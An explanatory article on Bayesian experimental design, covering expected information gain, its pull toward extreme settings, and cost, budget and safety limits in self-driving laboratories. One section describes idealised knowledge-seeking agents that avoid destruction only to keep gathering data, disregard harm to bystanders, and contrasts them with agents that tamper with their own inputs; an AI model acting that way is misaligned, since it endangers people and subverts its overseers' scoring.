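# Adding costs and safety limits to information-seeking experiments: Bayesian experimental design and self-driving laboratories

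## How experiments are scored for information, and why the score favours extreme ones

Bayesian experimental design is a branch of statistics that uses calculation to choose experiments. A researcher writes down what she already believes about some unknown quantity, lists the experiments she could run, and scores each by how much it would reduce her uncertainty on average. Then she runs the one with the highest score. Researchers use the method in psychology, physics, neuroscience, engineering and machine learning. It suits automation because a computer can redo the calculation after every result. Self-driving laboratories work similarly. Software chooses the next experiment, machines run it, and the software uses the result to update its model.

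The standard score measures only information. It ignores the reagents and working hours an experiment uses, as well as any damage to equipment or injury to staff. The most informative experiments are often harsh, so a person or machine that follows the score alone has a reason to prefer drastic experiments, meaning those that are highly informative but also likely to harm equipment, people or surroundings. Statisticians, roboticists and chemists have responded by adding prices, budgets and hazard limits to the score, but they disagree about which of these a laboratory should rely on for safety.

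### Prior, posterior and expected information gain

The ingredients are few. Call the unknown quantity θ, the experiment x and its outcome y. The prior, p(θ), is the set of probabilities that the researcher gives to the possible values of θ before the experiment. She also needs a model of the experiment, p(y | θ, x), which states how probable each outcome would be if θ had a particular value. Once the outcome is in, Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the revised probabilities for θ:

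p(θ | y, x) = p(θ) · p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the overall probability of the outcome, averaged over everything the prior allows.

To say how much she has learned, the researcher needs a measure of uncertainty, and the usual choice is Shannon entropy:

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is in base 2. A quantity with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, one with eight equally likely values has 3 bits, and one whose value is known for certain has 0 bits. The prior entropy is the total uncertainty before any experiment. The information gain from an outcome is the prior entropy minus the posterior entropy.

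A single outcome can have a negative gain. Someone who is 99% sure of a hypothesis and then sees a result that contradicts it ends up less sure than before. In any case nobody knows the outcome when choosing the experiment, so the score has to be an average over outcomes, each weighted by its predicted probability. This average is the expected information gain, or EIG:

EIG(x) = H(θ) − average over y of H(θ | y, x)

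In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed comparing experiments by the information they are expected to provide, for cases where the only purpose is to gain knowledge. The astronomer Loredo recounts in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* that Lindley later fitted this idea into a wider theory, in which the experimenter may maximise the average of any utility. Information has become the usual choice of utility, and Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) judge in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that it typically performs best.

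EIG has a second form, which turns out to explain most of its behaviour. Bayes' rule says that the ratio of posterior to prior, p(θ | y, x) / p(θ), equals p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x). Multiply the top and bottom of the first ratio by p(y | x) and it becomes

p(θ, y | x) / [ p(θ) · p(y | x) ]

which compares the joint probability of θ and y with what it would be if the two had nothing to do with each other. The average logarithm of this ratio is the mutual information between θ and y, the standard measure of how much either one reveals about the other. Huan and Marzouk (2011), in *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems*, give the derivation in a footnote. Since mutual information is symmetric, the roles of θ and y can swap:

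EIG(x) = H(y | x) − average over θ of H(y | θ, x)

The first term is how unpredictable the result is. The second is how unpredictable it would still be, because of noise, if θ were known. An experiment therefore scores well when its result is hard to predict because θ is unknown.

EIG is never negative, because an experiment cannot, on average, increase the researcher's uncertainty about θ. When θ has finitely many values, no campaign of experiments can yield more information on average than the prior entropy, which is all the uncertainty there is to remove. A continuous θ has no such limit, because the researcher can always determine its value to another decimal place.

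For most realistic models, EIG has no exact formula, so a computer has to estimate it by simulating many outcomes and, for each one, running a second round of simulation to estimate p(y | x). Rainforth and colleagues say this nested calculation has historically been the main obstacle to using Bayesian experimental design, and most of their review covers recent ways around it. Small examples don't need these methods.

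### Two tests on one reactor

Suppose a chemist has two hypotheses about how a reaction proceeds and finds them equally likely, so the prior entropy is 1 bit. A mild test points to the correct hypothesis 70% of the time, whichever one is true. It would leave her with probabilities of 70% and 30%, which have an entropy of 0.881 bits, so its EIG is 0.119 bits. A drastic test, which pushes the reactor close to its limits, is right 99% of the time. It would leave her with probabilities of 99% and 1% and an entropy of 0.081 bits, so its EIG is 0.919 bits. The drastic test costs five times as much as the mild one and has a 2% chance of destroying the reactor.

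| Test | How often it is right | EIG | Cost | Chance of destroying the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70% | 0.119 bits | 1 | 0% |
| Drastic | 99% | 0.919 bits | 5 | 2% |

Ranked by EIG alone, the drastic test wins by a factor of nearly eight. The last two columns of the table don't affect the choice. Even if the explosion also destroyed the data, the drastic test's score would fall only to 0.901 bits, because the test would still yield its 0.919 bits 98% of the time.

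If the chemist runs more than one test, she can use adaptive design, in which the posterior from each experiment becomes the prior for the next and she recomputes the EIG at every step. Two mild tests together have an EIG of 0.219 bits, a little less than twice 0.119, because the second partly repeats the first. If both agree, which happens 58% of the time, she reaches about 84% confidence. If they disagree, her confidence returns to its starting level. Picking the best next experiment at every step is a greedy rule, and Huan and Marzouk point out that it may not be the best plan over a long campaign. It is still the traditional rule because planning many steps ahead takes far more computation.

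### The pull towards the largest setting

The drastic test in this example is more accurate by stipulation. Ordinary measurement supplies a reason to expect such cases. Take an electrical sample with an unknown conductance θ. The experimenter applies a voltage x and reads the current:

y = θx + noise

Let the prior for θ and the noise both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, each with variance 1 in suitable units. The predicted current then has variance x² + 1, of which x² comes from ignorance of θ and 1 comes from the noise. The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant, so subtracting the noise term from the total gives

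EIG(x) = ½ log₂(1 + x²)

At x = 0 the experiment yields no information, because the current is pure noise. At x = 1 it yields 0.5 bits, and at x = 10 it yields 3.33 bits. Each further tenfold increase adds about 3.3 bits. Returns diminish, but the information keeps rising with x, so the best setting is always the largest one the apparatus allows. If the power supply goes up to 10,000 volts, the highest-scoring setting is 10,000 volts, even though the sample would burn long before then, because the formula doesn't account for damage to the sample.

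In this case, EIG increases with the ratio of signal to noise. A stronger push raises that ratio because it makes the effect of θ larger while the noise stays the same size. The pattern is not limited to this formula. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on EIG that depend on the experiment through a ratio of the same type as in the linear, normally distributed case.

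With several unknowns and several adjustable settings, the formula becomes the logarithm of a determinant. *cvxoptdes* (2026), which presents a package for the statistical language R, shows that maximising EIG in Bayesian linear regression amounts to finding a D-optimal design, roughly the one that shrinks the volume of plausible parameter values the most. The same determinant appears in *Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Experimental Design* (2013), which first normalises the size of every experiment. Without some such cap, scaling an experiment up would always raise its score.

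When experimental settings have upper and lower limits, the best values tend to be at those limits. For a linear model with only first-order terms and interactions between them, *Bayesian design of experiments for generalised linear models and dimensional analysis* (2016) notes that the corner points of the range suffice for an optimal design. A reactor with adjustable temperature, pressure and concentration has eight corner points, one of which is the hottest, highest-pressure and most concentrated run the equipment permits.

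### When extreme settings stop being informative

EIG often favours extreme experiments, but not always. This tendency weakens when the response saturates. If the ammeter in the example can read no higher than 60 units, then at a high enough voltage nearly every plausible value of θ gives the maximum reading, so the reading no longer distinguishes between them. As the voltage increases, EIG rises at first and then falls back towards zero.

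The preference for extreme settings also weakens when noise grows with the setting. If the fixed noise is joined by a second source whose standard deviation is a tenth of x, the score is 2.84 bits at x = 10 and 3.32 bits at x = 100, and it can never pass 3.33. Raising x still increases the score, but by so little that almost any other consideration could outweigh the gain. If the noise grows faster than the signal, the score peaks at an intermediate x and then declines.

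Huan and Marzouk give examples of both kinds of behaviour. In a small algebraic model with one setting that ranges from 0 to 1, EIG has local peaks at 0.2 and at the upper limit. The best single experiment is at the upper limit. When two experiments are planned together, the best choice is one at each peak, because the lower setting is more sensitive when θ is small and the upper one when θ is large. Their second example simulates shock-tube experiments, in which a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen heats up abruptly and ignites after a delay. They set the measurement noise at 10% of each signal, plus a small amount for the timing instruments. Here the most informative runs start near 975 kelvin, and the corners of the range are "in general not good design points". Two well-chosen runs constrained the reaction rates better than four runs at the corners.

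So a planner that maximises EIG will sometimes stop short of the limit without being told to. This is not a reliable safeguard, because saturation and growing noise depend on the instruments and the signal, and need not occur near the point where an experiment becomes dangerous. The ammeter might saturate well before or well after the sample burns.

### Sampling where least is known

If the noise is the same size everywhere, the second term in the symmetric form of EIG is constant and doesn't affect which experiment scores highest. Loredo writes that "we will learn the most by sampling where we know the least," which here means choosing the experiment whose outcome the model is most uncertain about.

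He demonstrates the rule on simulated measurements of a star that wobbles because a planet orbits it. After ten evenly spaced observations, the calculation selected the later night on which the plausible orbits gave the most widely differing predictions. A single measurement on that night cut the uncertainty in the planet's period by more than half and shrank the overall volume of plausible orbits by a factor of 5.8. The next two chosen measurements shrank it by further factors of 3.9 and 1.8, much faster than observations at random times would. These measurements carry no risk of harm, because observing a star does not affect it.

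In a laboratory, the rule usually operates through a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model of an unknown function, such as the yield of a reaction at every temperature, and it supplies a prediction and an uncertainty at every input. It rests on an assumption about how quickly the function can change: inputs close together should have similar outputs, and inputs far apart say little about each other. The uncertainty is therefore small next to past measurements and widens with distance from them. If the model's uncertainty at x has standard deviation σ(x) and the measurement noise has standard deviation s, one measurement at x has an EIG about the function of

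½ log₂(1 + σ(x)² / s²)

This is the conductance formula with the model's uncertainty, σ, in place of the voltage. If s is 1, another measurement near earlier runs, where σ might be 0.2, gives 0.03 bits of information. A measurement in an unexplored region, where σ might be 3, gives 1.66 bits.

The score favours unfamiliar experiments, which need not be extreme. If a laboratory had run only hot reactions, its planner would propose cold ones. But people who set up laboratories generally begin with settings they trust, so the untested settings are disproportionately ones they had some reason to avoid.

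A planner scores a distant experiment using a model fitted to data from elsewhere, so the 3.33 bits at x = 10 are correct only if current stays proportional to voltage up to that point. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* notes that three such scoring criteria all assume a correct hypothesis space, and suggests that this may be their main weakness. Loredo worries that the method might steer researchers away from the places where they should look for failures of the model. For example, if the relationship is a straight line, measurements at the two ends of the range are the most useful, but an experimenter who takes only those will never find a bend in the middle.

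### An agent whose only goal is information

In *Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design*, Cohn (1994) considered what a learner should do if its only aim is to learn, and used statisticians' methods to choose training queries for a neural network. Theorists of artificial intelligence went further and asked what would happen if an agent had no purpose other than learning.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, define such an agent. The agent starts with a countable list of hypotheses about how its world works. In the case they examine most closely, the list includes every environment that a computer program could simulate, including random ones, with more weight on simpler programs. The agent acts, observes, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chooses its actions to gather as much information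 about the world as possible. In the notation above, θ is the entire environment, x is a whole plan of action, and the agent maximises EIG summed over all the steps up to some horizon.

Scoring experiments by EIG rather than plain unpredictability keeps the agent from seeking out random noise. Earlier versions of the agent sought observations with high entropy, meaning ones they could not predict. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, explain that the entropy-seeking agent "gets distracted by noise". It may never leave a detector that emits random static, since each new reading is as unpredictable as the last. The information-seeking agent ignores the static. Suppose the detector gives 0 or 1 with equal chance under every hypothesis the agent considers. The outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, and its entropy given the true environment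 is also 1 bit, so the EIG, which is the difference between them, is zero. In a world without randomness the two agents behave alike, because anything unpredictable there can only reflect ignorance.

An information-seeking agent also has no reason to stop exploring. An ordinary reward-seeking agent must divide its time between exploring and exploiting what already works, because once it has found something good, exploring further means giving up reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) remarks that knowledge-seeking agents face no such trade-off and can spend all their time exploring. This makes them excellent learners, and according to Orseau and colleagues, their agent even learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

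This objective discourages destruction only because a wrecked laboratory produces no more data, which an agent that plans ahead takes into account. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Earlier, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau considered agents whose own program the environment can overwrite, and argued that the threat of death makes a knowledge-seeker "somewhat more timorous". The other agents they compared would tamper with their own inputs to obtain a perfect score, but the knowledge-seeker had nothing to gain from doing so, and they concluded that it might be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence.

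This caution is real, but the reactor example shows how small its effect can be. Suppose the choice between the two hypotheses is all the agent has left to learn. After the drastic test, an average of 0.081 bits of uncertainty remains. A 2% chance of losing the reactor therefore reduces the information the agent can expect to gain later by at most 2% of 0.081 bits, or about 0.0016 bits, while the drastic test's advantage over the mild test is 0.8 bits. The agent takes the drastic test when it has only a few steps left, although with unlimited time and free mild tests it could approach certainty without that loss.

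If the reactor could yield another 100 bits about other questions, the same 2% risk would mean an expected loss of 2 bits, more than the drastic test could ever return. The agent would then refuse the test or postpone it until the end of its horizon, when losing the reactor would no longer reduce the information it could gather. It protects the equipment only to the extent that the equipment can still provide useful data. Damage that leaves future observations intact, such as an injury to a bystander or a leak into a river that nobody is studying, never lowers the score.

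Self-preservation also does not protect every agent that explores thoroughly. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that a broad class of ideal learners ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

### What self-driving laboratories look for

Real laboratories differ greatly from these idealised agents, but they run a similar loop. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, breaks it into seven steps. The software represents current knowledge, selects the next experiment or batch of experiments, and translates that selection into a protocol that the machines can execute. The machines carry out the protocol. The system then collects and analyses the data, updates its model, and repeats the loop. A score such as EIG guides the second step, while damage happens at the fourth. King stresses that a false sentence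 from a language model is undesirable, but a wrong command to a physical laboratory can break equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard.

Many of these laboratories do not seek information for its own sake. King traces the modern design to Eve, a robot built for early-stage drug discovery. He says the usual aims are to search a space of experiments efficiently, optimise some objective, or learn a predictive model. Eve's successors look for better catalysts, new inorganic materials and improved proteins. Of the three aims, only learning a predictive model comes close to pure information-seeking. Eve's predecessor, Adam, also came close in its work on yeast genes, because it chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses.

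A laboratory searching for a good product typically uses Bayesian optimisation, which Rainforth and colleagues class as a special case of adaptive Bayesian design. In the information-based versions, the unknown quantity θ is the location of the best result, so an experiment is scored only on what it is expected to reveal about that location. This weakens the preference for extreme experiments. If the model predicts with high confidence that everything above 300 degrees turns to tar, a planner searching for high yields will stay below 300, whereas one designed to learn the chemistry may still go higher to find out how the tar forms. Some of the preference remains, because the planner cannot rule out a better product in the untried settings without testing a few of them. Neither yield nor information measures safety. The best catalyst, for example, may work best just below the temperature at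 which the reaction runs away.

The founders of the method knew that experiments have costs, and the mathematics can include them. Loredo notes that definite costs can be subtracted from the utility, but he lists how to convert them to the scale of information as an open problem. Huan and Marzouk mention penalties and resource constraints but leave them out, saying that they differ from one problem to the next.

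The three main additions in later work are cost penalties, budgets and safety constraints. A cost penalty accounts for the money, time or harm an experiment involves, either by subtracting a cost from the EIG or by dividing the EIG by that cost. A budget limits the total money, time or other resources that a whole campaign may use. A safety constraint excludes any experiment whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a permitted level, however informative it would be.

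## Charging each experiment a price

Hardly anyone values information alone, so in decision theory a complete objective includes what an experiment uses up as well as what it reveals. A chemist who uses a year's supply of a rare catalyst on one measurement has lost something she wanted, however much she learned.

Even someone who cares only about information should count costs, because the money or time she saves can go toward more experiments. Asano (2022), in *Sequential Bayesian experimental designs via reinforcement learning*, gives the example of locating a sound source by walking around and measuring loudness at different spots. The most informative sequence of spots may involve a lot of walking. A shorter route with slightly less informative stops could leave time for more measurements and so give a better answer.

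The costs here are money, time and materials. They are the easy case, since a laboratory can usually look them up.

### Ratio, subtraction and budget

Write c(x) for the cost of experiment x. The ratio rule chooses the experiment with the most information per unit of cost:

EIG(x) / c(x)

The subtraction rule chooses the experiment with the highest net value:

EIG(x) − w · c(x)

where w is the number of bits that one unit of cost is worth to the experimenter. The budget rule looks at the whole campaign instead of a single experiment:

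maximise the total EIG of x₁, x₂, …, x_T, subject to c(x₁) + c(x₂) + … + c(x_T) ≤ B

The ratio rule is popular because it needs no exchange rate between bits and money. If every price doubles, the ranking stays the same. For the same reason, the rule can never show that an experiment is too expensive to be worth running. The subtraction rule can show this, and when every remaining experiment scores below zero, it is time to stop. However, someone has to choose w. The budget rule requires a choice of B, which most laboratories have already made for other reasons.

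Under the ratio rule, the chemist's mild test scores 0.119 bits per unit of cost and the drastic test scores 0.919 / 5 = 0.184. The drastic test still ranks higher, but its advantage falls from a factor of nearly eight to about one and a half. The ranking would change only if the drastic test cost more than 7.7 times as much as the mild test.

Under the subtraction rule, too, the chemist would not choose the mild test first at any exchange rate w. The drastic test scores higher whenever w is below 0.2, and both scores are negative once w passes 0.184, so she runs either the drastic test or nothing.

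With a budget of 5, she can run either one drastic test, with an EIG of 0.919 bits, or five mild ones, with a combined EIG of 0.447 bits. With a budget of 4, she can't run the drastic test, so she runs four mild ones, with a combined EIG of 0.381 bits. The budget prevents the dangerous test only when it is smaller than that test's price.

Real campaigns often have more than one limit. Harman and Benková (2014), in *Approximate D-optimal Experimental Design with Simultaneous Size and Cost Constraints*, study experiments with limits on both the number of trials and the total cost. Suppose a researcher is comparing a baseline condition, which costs 1 unit per trial, with a treated condition, which costs 9. If only the number of trials is limited, the best design splits the trials evenly. If only money is limited, it splits the money evenly, which means nine baseline trials for every treated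 one. With at most 100 trials and 300 units, neither split is possible, because 50 trials of each would cost 500 units and an even split of the money would take about 167 trials. The best design is 75 baseline trials and 25 treated ones, which reaches both limits.

### Dividing by cost over a long campaign

The ratio rule looks only one step ahead. After each result, the experimenter updates her beliefs and picks the experiment with the highest ratio of expected information gain to expected cost. Kujala (2016), in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*, proves that as her total spending grows without limit, the precision she obtains per unit of cost approaches the best that any strategy could achieve, including strategies that plan the whole campaign ahead. The measure of precision is D-optimality.

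The theorem assumes that no experiment has an unlimited cost or is almost free. The probabilities of the outcomes must change smoothly with θ near its true value, and for any two values of θ, at least one available experiment must distinguish them. The true value must also be among those the model allows, an assumption made in nearly all of this literature.

The result applies only near the true value, so a rival explanation far from the truth may keep a small probability and still add to the overall uncertainty. Kujala also leaves open whether the rule is optimal for entropy, which is odd because the rule uses entropy to score experiments.

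In his example from psychology, an experimenter wants to find the weakest stimulus that an observer can detect. Each trial takes 1 unit of time if the observer detects the stimulus and 4 units if she doesn't, because she hesitates. A trial is most informative when she detects the stimulus half of the time. The ratio rule selects a slightly stronger stimulus, which she detects two-thirds of the time. Each trial then gives about 11% less information but takes 2 units on average instead of 2.5, so the experimenter reaches the same accuracy in 10% less time.

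### Cheap experiments that lead nowhere

In Bayesian optimisation, a common score is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new result would beat the best result so far, with worse results counting as zero. This score can also be divided by cost, but *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) proves that the resulting rule can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. For any factor, however large, there is a problem on which the best policy gains more than that many times as much as this rule does.

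Their proof uses cheap candidates whose results are all likely to be similar and expensive candidates whose results could be far better or far worse. Suppose, for example, that a laboratory has a budget of 100 units and can choose between 100 cheap candidates, at 1 unit each, and one expensive candidate, at 100 units. The results are independent, and every candidate has the same predicted quality as the best product so far. The uncertainty in that prediction has a standard deviation of 1 for each cheap candidate and 50 for the expensive one.

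Each cheap candidate has an expected improvement of about 0.4, and the expensive one has about 20. Per unit of cost, that is 0.4 for a cheap candidate and 0.2 for the expensive one, so the laboratory starts with a cheap candidate. This leaves 99 units, which is too little for the expensive one. The laboratory tests the rest of the cheap candidates instead, and the best of them beats the starting point by about 2.5 on average. The expensive candidate would have improved on it by about 20 on average, eight times as much. If the number of cheap candidates, the budget, and the price and standard deviation of the expensive candidate all grow a hundredfold, that factor rises to more than 500.

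Ignoring cost is no safer. Astudillo and colleagues prove the same result for plain expected improvement. In their example, the cheap candidates are almost as uncertain as the expensive ones, but the laboratory spends its whole budget on one expensive candidate when testing many cheap ones would have been far better.

Kujala's theorem and this one may seem to contradict each other, since both are about dividing a value by a cost. They don't, and the main reason is that information adds up. The EIG of a campaign is the sum of the EIGs of its steps, each calculated after the earlier results, so a hundred small amounts of information can make a large one. In a search for the best product, only the best result counts, and ninety-nine mediocre candidates are worth nothing once the hundredth has beaten them. Astudillo and colleagues make this point by comparison with the knapsack problem, in which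 someone packs items of different values and sizes into a limited space. There the values do add up, and choosing items by value per unit of size secures at least half of the best possible total. (Strictly, this holds if items can be packed repeatedly, or if the packer also checks the single most valuable item.)

The size of the budget also matters. In Kujala's theorem, the budget grows without limit while the cost of each experiment stays bounded, so eventually no single experiment makes much difference. In the counterexample, one experiment uses the whole budget.

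A short information-seeking campaign therefore has no such protection. Suppose the chemist's drastic test cost 8 units instead of 5 and her budget were 8. The mild test now has the slightly higher ratio, 0.119 bits per unit against 0.115, so she follows the ratio rule and runs it. That leaves her 7 units, too few for the drastic test. If she spends her whole budget on mild tests, the eight of them have a combined EIG of 0.60 bits, whereas one drastic test would have given her 0.92. A cautious person might prefer the mild tests anyway, but the rule compares only information and cost.

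A common fix, called cost cooling, divides an experiment's expected benefit by its cost raised to a power that falls from 1 to 0 as the budget runs out. This discourages expensive experiments early on and tolerates them later. Astudillo and colleagues object that it still doesn't calculate an experiment's value given the remaining budget. It also assumes costs are known, when often they aren't. In the benchmark problems they examined, running times varied by up to a factor of ten, and the only way to find out how long a run takes is to do it. Their method predicts costs with a second Gaussian process and plans several steps ahead, so it can choose a run partly to learn whether experiments in that region cost less than predicted.

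### Pandora's box and when to stop

Planning several steps ahead is slow, but it is unnecessary in the well-known Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman named and solved in 1979. In this problem, someone faces several closed boxes, each with a hidden reward and a fee for opening it. She knows the probability of each possible reward in every box. At any time she can pay to open another box, or stop and keep the best reward she has found.

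The solution gives each box a fair value g. This is the reward she would need to have in hand already for opening the box to be just not worth the fee:

expected improvement of the box over g = fee

She opens the boxes in order of fair value, highest first, and stops when the best reward so far is at least as high as the fair value of every box still closed. If the rewards are independent, no other policy does better on average.

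The best catalyst to test first can be one that is worth less on average and costs more to test. Suppose one catalyst is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, and costs 10 to test. Its fair value g solves ½(100 − g) = 10, so g = 80. Another is worth either 60 or 80, also with equal chances, and costs 2 to test, so its fair value is 76. The chemist should begin with the first catalyst because its fair value is higher. If it is worth 100, she can stop, and if it is worth nothing, she can still test the second. This order yields 74 on average after testing costs, compared with 73 for starting with the second.

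In *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024) turn the fair value into a score for Bayesian optimisation. At each step they calculate it from the Gaussian process's current predictions and test the candidate with the highest value. They set the fee to w · c(x), where w is the exchange rate between cost and quality. This is a form of the subtraction rule that includes a stopping rule. Expected improvement per unit cost has no comparable stopping rule, and if every experiment has the same cost, it makes the same choices whether that cost is a fraction of a penny or a million pounds.

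The index also connects the subtraction rule with the budget rule. Xie and colleagues prove that if the boxes are independent and the budget applies to average spending, the index policy is the best possible for some value of w. A smaller budget corresponds to a larger w, and so to less exploration. Setting a budget therefore also implicitly sets an exchange rate.

Candidates in a real laboratory are rarely independent, since the result of a run at 200 degrees helps a lot in predicting the result at 205. The index uses these connections to update its predictions but ignores them when it values the next step. Xie and colleagues expected this to matter less in problems with many adjustable settings, where most candidates are far apart, and their tests mostly supported this. On random functions with 16 settings, the index clearly beat a method that plans several steps ahead. With 32 settings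 and equal costs, nothing they tried did better than random search. On simulated applications, the index matched or beat other methods at pest control and landing a spacecraft, but it did poorly at a robot pushing task, where versions of expected improvement did better.

Most of these tests fixed the budget in advance, so they measured how well the index chooses experiments more than how well it determines when to stop. One version used the stopping rule to adjust w. It started with a high w, halved it whenever the stopping condition was met, and then continued experimenting. This made the results less sensitive to the initial choice of w, which is useful when nobody knows what w should be.

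### Planning under a budget with COPEx

Information-seeking campaigns need a different approach because the value of one result depends heavily on the others. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents COPEx, a planner that maximises total EIG under limits that can change from one campaign to the next.

COPEx keeps a record, called the constraint state, of whatever determines which experiments are currently allowed, such as the remaining budget or a sensor's position. If 40 units of budget remain and an experiment costs 15, running it changes the state to 25, and any experiment that costs more than 25 is no longer allowed.

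To choose an experiment, COPEx builds a scenario tree. It takes a candidate for the next experiment, simulates one or more possible results, picks a follow-up experiment for each, and repeats this to a fixed depth. Each branch has its own simulated data and remaining budget. The tree's score is the EIG of all its experiments, averaged over the simulated results. An optimiser adjusts the experiments together to raise this score without breaking a limit on any branch. The laboratory then runs only the first experiment. Once the real result is in, COPEx builds a new tree to choose the next one.

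Each point in the tree needs its own posterior, and calculating them all by standard methods would take far too long. Guo and colleagues train a neural network before the campaign starts. They draw many values of θ from the prior, simulate a dataset for each, and train the network to compute an approximate posterior directly from a dataset. A second network, trained without any constraints, provides the optimiser's starting experiments. In one test, a single tree that started from these experiments scored higher than the best of ten that started from random ones, and took much less time.

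COPEx was tested on three kinds of simulated task. In one, a sensor had to locate the source of a signal in 30 measurements and could move only a short distance between them. COPEx obtained more information than either of the two methods it was compared with at every distance limit, and the difference grew as the limit became tighter.

Another task came from behavioural economics. A participant compares two baskets of goods and rates how much better one is than the other, and the experimenter infers the participant's preferences from the ratings. Large changes between consecutive questions can confuse people, so a question cost more the more it changed the baskets, and the campaign ended when the budget ran out. The comparison methods were VPCE, which optimises one experiment at a time, and RL-BOED and ALINE, which train a policy in advance.

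| Method | Total EIG, budget 100 | Total EIG, budget 150 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPEx, no lookahead | 5.26 | 6.12 | 10 |
| COPEx, one step of lookahead | 7.03 | 7.47 | 19 |
| COPEx, three steps of lookahead | 6.36 | 6.94 | 29 |
| VPCE | 2.18 | 2.54 | 106 |
| RL-BOED | 4.93 | 4.98 | 0.002 |
| ALINE | 4.46 | 5.70 | 0.07 |

One step of lookahead raised the total by about a third at the smaller budget. With 100 units to spend, it gained more than the version without lookahead did with 150. Three steps did worse than one. Guo and colleagues suggest that small errors in the learned posterior build up along the deeper branches until they outweigh the benefit of looking further ahead.

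The remaining task was to learn the shape of a mathematical function when measurements cost more in some places than others. COPEx divided information by a weighted cost, as in the ratio rule, but for several steps at once. For the same spending, it predicted the function more accurately than four methods based on Gaussian processes. Deeper planning helped when the budget covered only about ten measurements, but the version without lookahead did just as well when the budget covered about twenty. This fits Kujala's result that planning only one step ahead loses little when the budget is large.

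The method's tree grows exponentially with depth, and its optimiser works best for settings that vary continuously, such as temperature. Choosing between ten reagents would need a different optimiser. All the tests were simulations in which the planner had a suitable model to learn from, and Guo and colleagues say that handling a wrong model is still an unsolved problem.

### The Robot Scientist's reagent bill

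A physical laboratory was using prices to choose experiments long before this. In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) built a system to work out which yeast genes produce which enzymes. It grew yeast strains that each lacked one gene, and added chemicals to the growth medium to see which restored growth. If a strain grows only when given a particular chemical, the missing gene is probably needed to make that chemical.

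Aberystwyth University's project page, *Proof of Principle Experiments*, lists relative costs for the nine available chemicals, from 10 for anthranilate to 9,375 for phosphoenolpyruvate. With eight genes and 45 ways to add one or two chemicals, the robot had 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken it more than 180 days, so the team limited each investigation to five rounds.

The system turned the budget rule around. It took the answer as fixed and tried to reach it for as little money as possible. Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, set out the calculation. Let M be the set of hypotheses still in play, and let q be the probability that the yeast grows in experiment x. The expected cost of finding the correct hypothesis is then

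EC(M) = minimum over x of [ c(x) + q · EC(M if it grows) + (1 − q) · EC(M if it doesn't) ]

and it is zero when only one hypothesis remains. An exact solution has to consider every possible sequence of experiments and results, which quickly becomes impossible. So the system estimated the cost of finishing as the average price of an experiment multiplied by the number of experiments still needed, and it estimated that number from the entropy of the remaining hypotheses. An experiment with a yes-or-no result can supply at most 1 bit, so 3 bits of uncertainty call for at least three more experiments. Entropy comes into this rule as a forecast of future spending.

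King and colleagues compared the system with two simpler strategies on a part of yeast metabolism that biologists already understood. It cost a third as much as always running the cheapest remaining experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. According to the news site Hayadan, these savings are for reaching 70% accuracy, and the final accuracies were 79.5% for the system, 73.9% for cheapest-first and 57.4% for random choice. Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, quotes the team's report that in initial trials with nine graduate computer scientists and biologists, the best of them needed about as many rounds as the system.

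The comparison with cheapest-first is more informative than the comparison with random choice. One chemical costs nearly a thousand times as much as another, so avoiding the expensive chemicals would account for much of the hundredfold saving over random choice. The remaining factor of three comes from weighing price against information. The task was also to rediscover known results. King told Robohub that the 2004 work automated the individual steps of the scientific method but not the complete cycle, and that it produced no new science. New science came with Adam in 2009.

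The approach is still in use. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* applies a related method to a much larger model of metabolism, with some of the known gene functions deleted. In simulation, the method recovered the deleted functions for a tenth of the reagent cost of choosing experiments at random.

### What a budget limits

A budget puts a firm limit on spending, but it limits damage only if the price of each experiment includes the risk of damage. Suppose the chemist has ten separate questions like her first one and a budget of 50. She can afford a drastic test for every question, but if she runs all ten, she has an 18% chance of destroying the reactor. The budget doesn't account for this risk because the price of 5 covers only reagents and working time.

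She could add the expected cost of replacing the reactor to the price of each test. If a new reactor costs 1,000 units, a 2% chance of losing it adds 20, and the drastic test now costs 25. Its ratio falls from 0.184 to 0.037 bits per unit, well below that of the mild test. The ranking reverses for any reactor that costs more than about 137 units. The strongest argument for pricing is that, when equipment has a known replacement cost, including that cost can lead an information-seeker to avoid a drastic experiment without any special safety rule.

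But a budget made of expected charges limits only average damage. If each drastic test is charged at 25 units, a budget of 50 allows two, with a 4% chance that one of them leads to a bill of 1,000, twenty times the budget. To limit the actual loss, the chemist would have to set aside the full price of a new reactor before every drastic test, so with only 50 units she could never run one.

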